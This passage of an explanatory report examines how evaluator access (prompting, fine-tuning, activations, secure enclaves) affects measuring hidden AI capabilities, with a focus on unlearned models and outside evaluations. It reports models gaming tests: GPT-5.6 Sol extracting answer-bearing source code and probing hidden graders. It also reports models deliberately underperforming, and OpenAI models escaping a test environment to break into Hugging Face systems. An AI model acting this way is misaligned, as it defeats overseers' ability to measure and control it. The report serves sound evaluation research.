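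Hossain and colleagues extended TamperBench, their study of 21 small models, to two larger ones. They fine-tuned each on 64 harmful examples and tried 30 settings. On the same 0-to-1 scale as before, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the version with eight billion weights. Llama-3-70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its smaller counterpart. The larger models were no better protected against fine-tuning. But TamperBench measures willingness to help and includes no testers limited to prompts, so its results don't show how many of those answers a good prompt would have got.

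Evaluators have mostly not used the weights of the largest models. Casademunt and colleagues tested their two best query methods on DeepSeek-R1, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B. All three had scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on the censored questions, and both methods raised the scores substantially. The researchers didn't try fine-tuning or steering because the models were too big. Prompting therefore works on large censored models, but nobody knows how much more fine-tuning or steering would have elicited.

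The closest thing to a full comparison at scale is OpenAI's work on the larger gpt-oss model, which has about 120 billion weights. Wallace and colleagues had every kind of access. In cybersecurity, where reinforcement learning had made little difference, they also tried training the model to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, choosing the best of several runs, and letting the model choose among its own next moves. None of these added more than four percentage points. Because nobody knew gpt-oss's true ability beforehand, the researchers could report how much the scores changed, but not whether the model had hidden ability or what share of it they had found.

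### Did the training teach the answers?

The most serious objection to the results on unlearned models is that fine-tuning may have put the knowledge back instead of uncovering it. Feng and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the study by Che and colleagues, tested whether this can happen. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about 200 invented authors and trained Phi-1.5 on some of them. Its score on the other questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 was released before the authors were invented, so it can't have known anything about them and must have picked up patterns in how the questions were written. An evaluator who saw such a rise in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

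That explanation fits Che and colleagues' fine-tuning poorly. They trained on passages from biology papers, which wouldn't reveal how the test's questions were written. In one run, they took a single training step on 64 passages of at most 512 tokens each, from papers that the unlearning was supposed to leave alone. Scores rose by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight unlearning methods. WMDP-Bio has nearly 1,300 questions, so each of those models answered over 300 more correctly. One step on 64 harmless passages is unlikely to have taught them that much biology. By the standard of *Bits That Count*, such a large gain from so little data suggests that the models already had the knowledge.

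There is more reason to doubt the prompt search results. Che and colleagues ran the searches on 64 multiple-choice questions from the test itself, which they then left out of the scoring, so the searches could have picked up the sort of pattern that Phi-1.5 learned. If they did, the prompts' shares are too high and the real gap is wider.

Feng and colleagues go further and argue that an optimized prompt might carry the answers. Stating one of four options takes two bits, so getting 55% of 1,300 questions right would take about

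$$1300\times 2\times 0.55 = 1430 \text{ bits}.$$

A prompt of 100 tokens, each chosen from a vocabulary of 32,000, can hold about 1,500 bits. That is enough room for the answers, but it doesn't show that the prompt contains them. Łucki and co-authors built their prompt from fewer than ten questions, which can't have supplied the answers to the rest. However, the search also used the original model's activations, which might have supplied them.

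To show that a prompt can carry knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test until the model had memorized it, then optimized a prompt for that model using seven questions. When they gave the prompt to the original Llama model, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. This suggests that the prompt carried knowledge of the test, but a prompt optimized without leaked answers might also have raised the score, as prompts did with the original Llama-3-8B. Testing a second prompt, optimized on a model that had never seen the test, would help separate the two explanations.

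Choosing the training data carefully removes much of the doubt. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) fine-tunes unlearned models only on text that doesn't directly answer the test questions. The models therefore can't copy answers from that text, but the results for Phi-1.5 show that they could still learn to guess well.

### Picking a letter and writing an answer

The shares in the table also depend on the scoring method. Feng and colleagues scored the same models by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D, by comparing the probabilities of the four answers written out in words, and by letting the model write freely and checking what it wrote. The prompt that scored 53.9% by letter scored only 26.3% when the model had to write its answer. Fine-tuning restored the original scores by letter, but restored much less of the scores based on the probabilities of written-out answers, particularly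 for models unlearned with a method called NPO.

So a model might recover 91% of its score on a multiple-choice test and still be of little use to someone who wants instructions. The steering result at the end of the previous section had the same weakness.

The effect on the gap between prompts and fine-tuning is less clear. The comparison still holds if written answers shrink both shares in proportion, but if fine-tuning mostly restores the habit of picking the right letter, much of its lead might disappear. Che and colleagues' comparison can't show which is the case.

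### How far the result carries

These results may not hold for larger models, where the gap could be narrower or wider. A stronger model follows instructions better, so a well-written prompt may get more out of it than any prompt got out of Llama-3-8B. It can also reason about its situation, which might make a hidden skill harder to reach by prompting.

A bigger limitation is that the skill was hidden by unlearning, which trains a model to answer badly on one subject whatever the prompt. Comparing prompting with fine-tuning on such a model therefore shows prompting at its least effective. Most closed models that score low do so for other reasons, such as refusals, poor tools, too few attempts or a real lack of knowledge. The 5% and 91% figures apply best to a closed model whose developer has used unlearning, or to one that deliberately and successfully underperforms. They would be a poor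 estimate for an ordinary model that needs only a better prompt.

Results on one test may not carry over even to a similar one. UK AISI ran its own biology test on the same 65 models. After the researchers controlled for the general link between the two tests, most of the methods' success on WMDP-Bio did little to predict scores on UK AISI's test.

For a closed model that people will only ever query, fine-tuning results seem to help a little in predicting what users will manage with prompts. Che and colleagues used the results of four other methods to predict how well the best prompt method would do on a model. The correlation between prediction and outcome was 0.77 when all four were prompt methods, and 0.83 when some of them changed the activations or weights. This improvement is much smaller than the benefit of fine-tuning for finding out what a model knows.

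### An experiment that would settle more of it

A convincing test would use an open model at least as large as Qwen3.5-397B and have it hide a skill it could not have learned elsewhere, such as writing in an invented programming language. One copy of the model would learn the language from a manual and then be trained to write it badly. A second copy would get the same training but never see the manual. Both would score close to zero, and the evaluators wouldn't know which copy had learned the language.

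Equally matched teams would then work on both copies, each with one of four levels of access.

| What a team may use | What its score would show |
|---|---|
| Chat with the released version | What a product user could get |
| Chat with a helpful-only version, with the raw chain of thought | How far the right version makes up for having no other access |
| Token probabilities, prefills and unfiltered fine-tuning as well | Whether training brings out more than prompting |
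| The weights | Whether internals add anything to fine-tuning |

Programs make a good test because the model has to write them in full and a computer can check them. No team would see the manual or the test problems.

Evaluators usually lack a comparison model like the copy that never saw the manual. If fine-tuning raised that copy's score by 15 points and the other copy's by 60 (again invented), then between 45 and 60 points of the larger gain probably came from knowledge the model already had, because it wouldn't need to learn what it already knew. The measure from Donoway and colleagues would provide a second check.

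Greenblatt and colleagues warned that recently planted skills may be easier to recover, so the same teams should also work on knowledge that the developer suppressed, such as the censored history in Qwen's models, and on ordinary hacking and biology tasks. Because nobody knows how well the models can do on the hacking and biology tasks, the experiment could only compare the teams' scores with each other. Each kind of access would also need several teams, or one gifted prompter could decide the result.

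The work would be expensive but feasible. A model with 397 billion weights takes up 794 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, while a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte chips holds 640. Dombrowski and colleagues estimate that their own fine-tuning software can handle up to about 300 billion weights on such a server. A university group might struggle to get more than one server, but a government institute or a large company could link several together.

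If the team chatting with the helpful-only version scored within a few points of the team with the weights on both the planted language and the ordinary tasks, the gap in Che and colleagues' table would look like a feature of unlearning in small models. If the chatting team again recovered 5% where the others recovered 90%, a low score from queries alone would be very weak evidence that a large model lacks a skill. A wide gap on the planted language and a narrow one on most ordinary tasks seems more likely to me than either of these results.

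## Whether limited access has lowered the results of outside evaluations

No developer has published a comparison of that kind for a closed model, so the evidence about real evaluations is indirect and comes mostly from evaluators' remarks about what they lacked. These remarks show that outside teams have often worked under tight limits. They are much weaker evidence that the limits lowered a particular score, and weaker still that a higher score would have changed a decision.

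### What evaluators have said about their own tests

In April 2025, METR attached a warning to its results for two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR had worked quickly and used only simple scaffolds (software that lets a model run commands and use tools). METR expected more elicitation effort to produce higher scores.

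METR had little time and used simple scaffolds, but it predicted the higher scores rather than measuring them. It had good reason to predict them, because when it tested OpenAI's earlier o1 models, a small amount of work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. But with more time, METR could have built better scaffolds through the same interface, so this shortfall belongs to $E(a)-S$, the part that comes from permitted methods an evaluator didn't try or tried badly.

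It is also unclear whether a better test would have changed OpenAI's assessment of o3 and o4-mini. After its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the company's own evaluations, OpenAI judged both models to be below its High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. METR's scores could have risen a good deal without changing that judgment.

The tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year were also short. Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators can usually find only obvious problems in so little time. They rarely have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat failed runs. Apollo was concerned that the model's low rates of deception might be partly due to its awareness of being tested. Neither point shows that the evaluators missed a dangerous capability. To show that, someone would have to test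 the same model for longer and find one.

In 2024, UK AISI wrote that good evaluations required access to a helpful-only version of the model alongside the one the developer planned to release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and fine-tuning through an interface. It called this essential for eliciting a model's full capabilities. It also asked for regular conversations with the developer's technical staff, including about elicitation techniques and internal results. UK AISI has tested many models, so its opinion deserves weight, but it is weaker evidence than a comparison of scores with and without fine-tuning.

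Evaluators' remarks probably underrepresent the effect of missing access. A team notices when a tool breaks or time runs out, but if the developer didn't allow fine-tuning, the team can't know that fine-tuning on a single demonstration would have doubled the model's score. The documented complaints would therefore be mostly about time and tools even if missing access had lowered scores just as much.

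Evaluators could test whether limited access lowered their earlier results by fine-tuning retired models and comparing the new scores with the ones they published before release. Developers have less to lose by allowing fine-tuning on a model they have retired. A large difference would be direct evidence that the original result was too low, as long as the evaluators used the same scaffold and budget both times and checked that the training hadn't taught the skill.

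### More access, but no clear answer

METR had much better access when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final model, the "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up the software, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

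The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests that would grade its work. How METR treated these attempts heavily affected its estimate.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
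|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

METR estimated the horizon of the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. Changing only the scoring rule shifted the GPT-5.6 Sol estimate by a factor of more than 20.

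The lowest estimate may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. The highest is probably too high, because it credits the model with solving tasks it may only have known how to cheat on. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

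Raw reasoning can help an evaluator find cheating, but it can't show how well the model would have done without cheating. METR suspects that the prompts in its scaffold and the exact wording of the tasks also affect how often models cheat. More time to reword the instructions, close the loopholes and rerun the tasks might therefore have helped more than access to activations. Fine-tuning might also have helped if METR could have trained the model to stop cheating, but the model might have learned to hide its cheating instead.

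METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol wouldn't enable fully automated AI research. It based this partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR relied on OpenAI's information for what it couldn't establish through its own measurement, so its conclusion depends on that information being reliable.

This case gives good reason to doubt that more access always produces a better result. It is weaker evidence about white-box access, because everything METR could do with the model counts as black-box access in the broad sense.

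### Scores that come out too high

Limited access can also make a score too high. The inequality $E(\text{black}) \le E(\text{white})$ compares the best performance that each level of access could draw out, assuming the evaluator measures it correctly. An evaluator who can't see the raw reasoning may count cheating as success. One who knows nothing about the training data may not realize the model has already seen the test questions. One who has only a few days may publish a surprising success without repeating the test. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect more time and information to reduce false alarms as well as missed capabilities.

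Suppose a model honestly solves 40 of 100 tasks and cheats on another 15 (the numbers are invented). A team that sees only the answers counts all 55 as successes. A team that can also read the model's raw reasoning catches 12 of the cheating attempts and reports 43. If fine-tuning would have raised the number of honest solutions to 50, the first team's score is five too high and the second team's is seven too low. The first team is closer despite having less access, but only because the 15 cheated tasks it counted partly offset the 10 honest solutions it failed to elicit.

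Readers can't correct a published score by adding a fixed amount for limited access. Limited access can make a score too high or too low, depending on what the evaluator couldn't see and what it couldn't do.

### What the rules require

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the most detailed official standard for outside evaluations, but it binds only the companies that sign it. Appendix 3.5 currently requires signatories to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (cited in Charnock, Williams and colleagues, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The code also calls for "appropriate" access, information and time. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but doesn't specify which kinds of model access are appropriate.

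Twenty business days is four weeks, so the tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a quarter of that time or less. A year later, Apollo had even less time with GPT-6 Astra, only three days. These cases show that four weeks was not yet normal practice, though they don't prove that either company broke the code, since "most" allows for exceptions. A longer window causes delay, and the developer may keep changing the model while the evaluators test an earlier version.

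AEF-1, a voluntary standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", so how much access is sufficient depends on what the evaluator claims. Queries are enough to support the claim that a model failed a set of tasks under certain conditions, but not the claim that it lacks the skill. An evaluator with only query access can therefore meet the standard by making the narrower claim.

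Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with its rules on safety frameworks. But an auditor could confirm that a company had followed its published framework without measuring what any of its models can do.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some evaluators now work inside AI companies instead of testing models from outside. Charnock, Williams and colleagues date the first such assessment to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).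 A month later, OpenAI announced its agreements with four organizations. The table shows what each arrangement could add to measuring capability.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Value for measuring capability |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up the company's research | Evidence from real work, though readers can't see most of the key evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misconduct in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Experiments on training snapshots, aimed at misconduct |
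| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Some help in judging whether a low score could be deliberate |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs, by studying the models' internals | Possible clues to hidden skills, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of internal alignment tests | Little directly |

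None of the four assessors at OpenAI has the main job of finding the highest score a model can reach on a dangerous task, but some of the material they may see would help with that. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an announcement in which OpenAI lists model snapshots and training data among the resources it provides, depending on what each assessment needs. Snapshots could serve as the comparison models that fine-tuning tests usually lack, and training data would let an evaluator check whether a model had already seen the test questions. The list doesn't mention fine-tuning, but it may not be complete.

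Evaluators working inside a company don't always get access to the model. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that the investigators couldn't query the model involved. They could study records of what it had done but not test what else it could do.

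METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to a capability evaluation. A test suite can measure how well a model does on research tasks, but only the company's own records and staff can show how much the model speeds up the company's actual research. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has large gaps because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and state whether they depended on redacted evidence. The redactions didn't make METR's own judgment worse, but outsiders have to take much of it on trust, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

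### The dispute over OpenAI's pilot

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". By December, Apollo was complaining publicly that its access was too narrow. Alex Meinke, its head of research, said that OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI says the pilot gives Apollo access to models, training records and monitoring information, along with staff support and computing resources.

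Both descriptions could be accurate, since a company can provide many kinds of material about a small part of its work. Other evidence supports the complaint that the scope is narrow. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

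Limits on conversations with employees can lower capability scores, because an engineer may know that a model does much better with a certain tool or setting and the evaluator may never hear about it. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This seriously restricts claims about how the company behaves, but it affects capability scores less, because an evaluator can test a useful tip and publish the result.

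Other terms affect which scores the public sees. Transluce will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but its agreement forbids publishing results about such models. If the strongest models are internal, as they often are, the public record will understate what AI can do even when every published score is accurate. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This makes sense for a security flaw, but a capability score doesn't give the company a comparable problem to fix, although it may need time to strengthen its safeguards.

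### Is model access the main problem?

Many of these cases suggest that time, information, skill and independence matter more than deeper access to the model. METR had little time to test o3, Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5, and METR used information from OpenAI to reach its conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) also found that a risk report from Anthropic didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The problems included the sample size and wording of a survey about how people used the model, which METR could identify without querying any model.

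Outside evaluators already spend much of their effort on work other than testing models before release. Between March and early November 2026, METR's *Updates* list four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports or sections on risk, two tests of companies' monitoring systems and only two evaluations of models before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives one reason for the change, which is that some of the most serious risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. A test of the finished product would then come too late, however much access the evaluator had.

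Skill matters as well, and Anthropic wants evaluators to understand how tests of advanced models can go wrong. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Neither skill nor access seems able to fully replace the other.

An evaluator's independence mostly affects what it can ask for and publish. Under its agreement with METR for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI could legally stop METR from publishing conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change the conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI decides which of Transluce's requests for access to approve. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back might ask for less access, and the limits would then look like the evaluator's own choice.

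The case for prioritizing time and information is strongest when a model is trying its best but is limited by the evaluator's tools, and weakest when the model has a suppressed skill. In Che and colleagues' unlearned models, prompting recovered little of what changes to the weights or activations revealed, and another month of prompting might not have closed the gap. But access without enough time can also fail, as when the team searching for sandbagging models wrongly cleared Oak.

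An evaluator usually doesn't know in advance which kind of model it has. It should probably spend most of a limited evaluation on good tools, enough attempts and conversations with the developer, but insist on at least a short fine-tuning run on the most dangerous tasks. If that run barely changes the score, the evaluator has some evidence that the missing access wasn't lowering its results much. If the score rises sharply, the developer has a reason to extend the evaluation.

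### What a report should disclose about access

Readers can judge a low score only if they know how the evaluator got it. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good example because it lists the versions and information METR received, gives the estimate under each treatment of cheating, and explains OpenAI's right to review the text. Transluce has promised to go further by reporting what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It will use AEF-1 to document its working conditions.

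The record of refused requests is especially useful because, if a report says only that the evaluators didn't fine-tune the model, readers can't tell whether the developer refused, the team lacked the skill or nobody thought of it. A refusal suggests that restricted access lowered the result, while the other two explanations suggest that the team left a permitted method unused. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that developers give evaluators a specific reason for each refusal, and that evaluators state whether any redactions were material to their conclusions.

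A capability report also needs details that a review of company practices might leave out, such as the number of working days, the limits on queries and tokens, whether the score was still rising at the largest budget, how the evaluators counted refusals, and whether the developer's own staff had obtained a higher score. OpenAI told METR that METR's findings on GPT-5 didn't contradict the company's internal results. That is helpful, but the internal score would be much more informative.

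A report can include all this in a few sentences. It might state, for example, that a helpful-only model solved 20% of the tasks in five working days, that the score was still rising at the largest token budget, and that the developer refused a request for fine-tuning but reported an internal score of 35%. A reader would then know that 20% underestimated the model's best performance, and by at least 15 points if the two teams used the same tasks and scoring rules.

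## Whether deep access can be given without handing over the weights

Developers often refuse to allow fine-tuning or access to activations because they fear losing the weights. De facto white-box access would remove that objection by letting evaluators run their tests while only the results leave the machine that holds the model. Developers could build this in several ways, but *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

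| Design | What the evaluator can run | What protects the weights | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Functions the developer has written | The server returns only what those functions produce | Developers have sold parts of it, such as fine-tuning |
| Remote execution | The evaluator's own code | Checks on the code and its output | In use on open models, whose weights need no protection |
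| Confidential hardware | Code that both sides have approved | Encrypted memory, and signed proof of what is running | Pilots on one closed model, with queries only |
| Secure room | Almost anything | Locked premises and supervision | Governments use such rooms for classified material |
| Cryptographic proof | Whatever the developer agrees to run and prove | The weights never leave the developer | Too slow for large models |

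### Fixed functions or the evaluator's own code

Through a research interface, an evaluator can request functions the developer has defined, such as returning the activations at a chosen layer or fine-tuning a copy of the model, and the developer's servers run them. Toby Shevlane described the general approach in 2022 under the name structured access, and Bucknall and Trager's 2023 report proposed interfaces designed for researchers. With UK AISI's open-source tool *vLLM-Lens*, the evaluator only has to add a setting to an ordinary prompt to get activations or apply a steering vector.

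The developer can inspect every function before offering it, although functions that seem harmless on their own can leak secrets when combined, as log-probabilities and logit bias did for Carlini and colleagues. A bigger drawback for the evaluator is that somebody must have anticipated the right method. For example, an interface that could only add steering vectors would have ruled out Le and colleagues' method of setting activations to a target position.

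Remote execution avoids this problem by running whatever code the evaluator writes. Researchers already work this way with NNsight, a Python library, and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US service that hosts large open models. The researcher writes code that reads or changes the model's activations, NNsight sends it to NDIF's servers, and the researcher gets back the values the code saved. This lets researchers experiment on models too big for their university's own machines. Anyone can already download the models NDIF hosts, so code that saved a whole weight matrix would reveal nothing secret. With a closed model, an evaluator could copy the weights this way unless the server restricted the code or its output.

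### Sealed hardware

Restricting the code protects the developer, but the evaluator's test questions still run on the developer's machines. Confidential computing can protect both sides. Some processors can create a sealed environment called an enclave. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that no software can read, so even the company that runs the data centre can't look inside.

Each side also needs to know what the enclave will do with its files, and a process called remote attestation provides evidence of this. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

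1. As the enclave starts, it computes a hash of each layer of software. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the software does.
2. The chip signs these hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it.
3. Each side works out the hashes it expects, if necessary by rebuilding the software from public source code, and compares them with the signed ones.
4. If they match, the developer sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted tests.
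5. The enclave runs the code that both sides have approved and releases the agreed results.

Sometimes the code itself is secret. Trask and colleagues handle this by letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

The scheme depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer and on the rest of the software having no serious flaws. *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI*, by the security company CENSUS, reports on tests of Google's enclave machines with Nvidia H100 chips. The basic protections worked as intended, but some weaknesses needed attention. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by Trail of Bits, describes a more worrying review of a system that WhatsApp uses to process private messages. The review found 28 problems, eight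 of them severe enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy guarantees. In one case, the system loaded settings after it had computed the hashes, so the signed proof didn't cover those settings.

Attestation also doesn't prove that an evaluation is fair or scientifically correct, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) points out. If the evaluator's prompts are poor, the score will be too low, and the enclave will still certify it.

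### The Gemini pilot

The first trial of an enclave with a closed commercial model and secret tests took place in 2026. An earlier pilot by Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024 had used only public material: the old model GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. For the 2026 trial, Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. AVERI tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, on subjects such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological hazards. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that its PySyft software managed the exchange of files and approvals.

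*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's account, states that the evaluators couldn't see the weights and Google couldn't see the prompts. The evidence that Google couldn't see the prompts is weaker than the full design would provide. Removing Google's proprietary functions from the model's code would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead without being able to inspect everything. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave normally protects its users from a cloud company with little reason to favour either side, but here the cloud company also owned the model.

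The pilot probably made it much less likely that the prompts would leak into training data and inflate later scores. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives another reason for keeping the prompts secret, since a developer who knows the tests could train a model to underperform on them.

The pilot, however, was a very limited test of deep access. The evaluators sent prompts and read answers, without using activations, gradients or fine-tuning. The model was also small enough to run on a single H100 chip. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing did, and both would probably be harder for a company's newest model.

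### The 2026 proposal for reading activations

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 proposal on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, combines confidential hardware with a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface", which gives the evaluator analytical signals from inside the model but not the raw weights. It also includes an export pipeline that controls what leaves the enclave. The proposal is meant for finding suppressed capabilities, hidden mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that unlearning failed to remove. Queries look weakest in these cases, judging by Che and colleagues' results on unlearned models.

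The proposal includes a formal threat model and three ways to deploy the system, which distribute trust differently so that more developers might agree to take part. It claims only that the export pipeline would limit the risk of extraction, not remove it. According to the proposal, the confidential hardware is ready for production, but the instrumentation layer still has to be built and tested.

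Alejandro Tlaie Boria, then at Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran the closest thing to such a test. His design lets the evaluator read and steer activations, compute gradients with respect to the input, and see which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each token. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report how it performed on their company's enclave service. Tlaie ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, on eight Nvidia H200 chips. Confidential mode added 6.7% to the time taken to generate text normally and 33.4% when vLLM-Lens was also reading activations.

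Those percentages don't include a larger slowdown. Normally, the software records the long sequence of operations needed to generate a token and replays it with a single instruction. To read activations, vLLM-Lens has to turn this shortcut off and send the operations one at a time. This is slower on any machine, but the slowdown is greater in an enclave because the processor and the graphics chip have to encrypt everything they send each other. The timings below seem to come from a different model in the same set of tests, as GLM's percentages were lower.

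| Setup | Without confidential mode | With confidential mode | Added by confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut on | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Shortcut off | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Shortcut off, with vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

The time rose from 0.445 seconds for ordinary generation to 2.168 seconds for reading activations in an enclave, almost five times as long. Most of the increase came from turning off the shortcut and would have happened without any security. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest keeping the shortcut for the layers the evaluator isn't reading. An evaluator who only wants to run a probe could also generate the answers at full speed and then pass the finished transcripts through the instrumented model, which can process all their tokens at once.

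### From eight billion weights to trillions

Even with this slowdown, the technology has improved quickly. The prototype in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) had to run on ordinary processors because of the enclave technology it used. It ran Llama-3.1-8B at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. At the prototype's speed, a short agent run of 2.5 million tokens would take about 16 days.

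The prototype also shows how security measures can lower a model's score. Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model's weights to four bits each to fit it into the enclave, where it scored 51.4% on MMLU. The uncompressed model scored 58.9% on the graphics chip, though the context size also differed. An evaluator who reported only the first score would have created an elicitation gap by trying to protect the weights.

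Chips that support confidential computing mostly remove the need for such compression. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a research meeting in May, says that current systems are typically impractical for models whose weights take up several terabytes. Eight H200 chips hold about 1.1 terabytes, so a larger model needs several servers with encrypted links between them, which Trask and colleagues list as their next step. Also, as of October 2025, Google's own AI chips didn't support confidential computing, according to elsiejang1 in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, so a model that normally runs on them would have to be moved to other hardware for the test.

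### What an export limit can and can't stop

Suppose a model has $N$ weights of $b$ bytes each, and the export pipeline lets out at most $r$ bytes a day. Copying the whole model then takes at least

$$T=\frac{Nb}{r}$$

days. A trillion one-byte weights take up 1,000 gigabytes, so at one gigabyte a day, copying them would take about 1,000 days. In an evaluation lasting 20 business days, a thief could get 2% of the model.

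This assumes that the weights can leave only through the pipeline and that the thief wants an exact copy. A thief who accepted a copy with half a byte per weight would need only 500 days, and ten evaluators who pooled their exports could finish an exact copy in 100 days. The developer would therefore need to limit total exports across all evaluators as well as each evaluator's daily exports.

The same limit would change how evaluators work. In a model with a width of 16,000, the activations for one token at one layer take up 32 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Exporting just one layer's activations for a transcript of about 31,000 tokens would use up the day's gigabyte. Evaluators would do better to run the probe inside the enclave and export one number per answer. Even plain text can exceed the limit, since the million tokens a minute assumed earlier for a week of testing would come to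 nearly six gigabytes a day.

An export limit does little to protect a model's architecture. A single list of activations reveals the model's width, and the number of layers takes only one byte to export. Some activations are also copies of weights. A language model first looks up each token in a table of embeddings, so an evaluator who can read the activations at that point can copy the table row by row. With 100,000 tokens and a width of 10,000, the table contains a billion numbers, which would take one day to export at one byte each. That is only a thousandth of the model, as the formula predicts, but a developer would probably still want to block access to that layer.

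The limit also doesn't prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model to imitate the original's outputs. At about four bytes per token, a gigabyte holds 250 million tokens, enough for 25,000 worked solutions of 10,000 tokens each. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that their design may still allow someone to extract a model through prompts.

The strictest defence is to export only a final score, as Schnabl and colleagues' audit protocol does. But with only the score, the evaluator couldn't notice cheating, and a 0.0 would be as ambiguous as gpt-oss's score on the biology test. A better compromise for measuring capability would be to let evaluators read the transcripts on a secure screen and take away only scores and short notes.

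### Debugging a model nobody can watch

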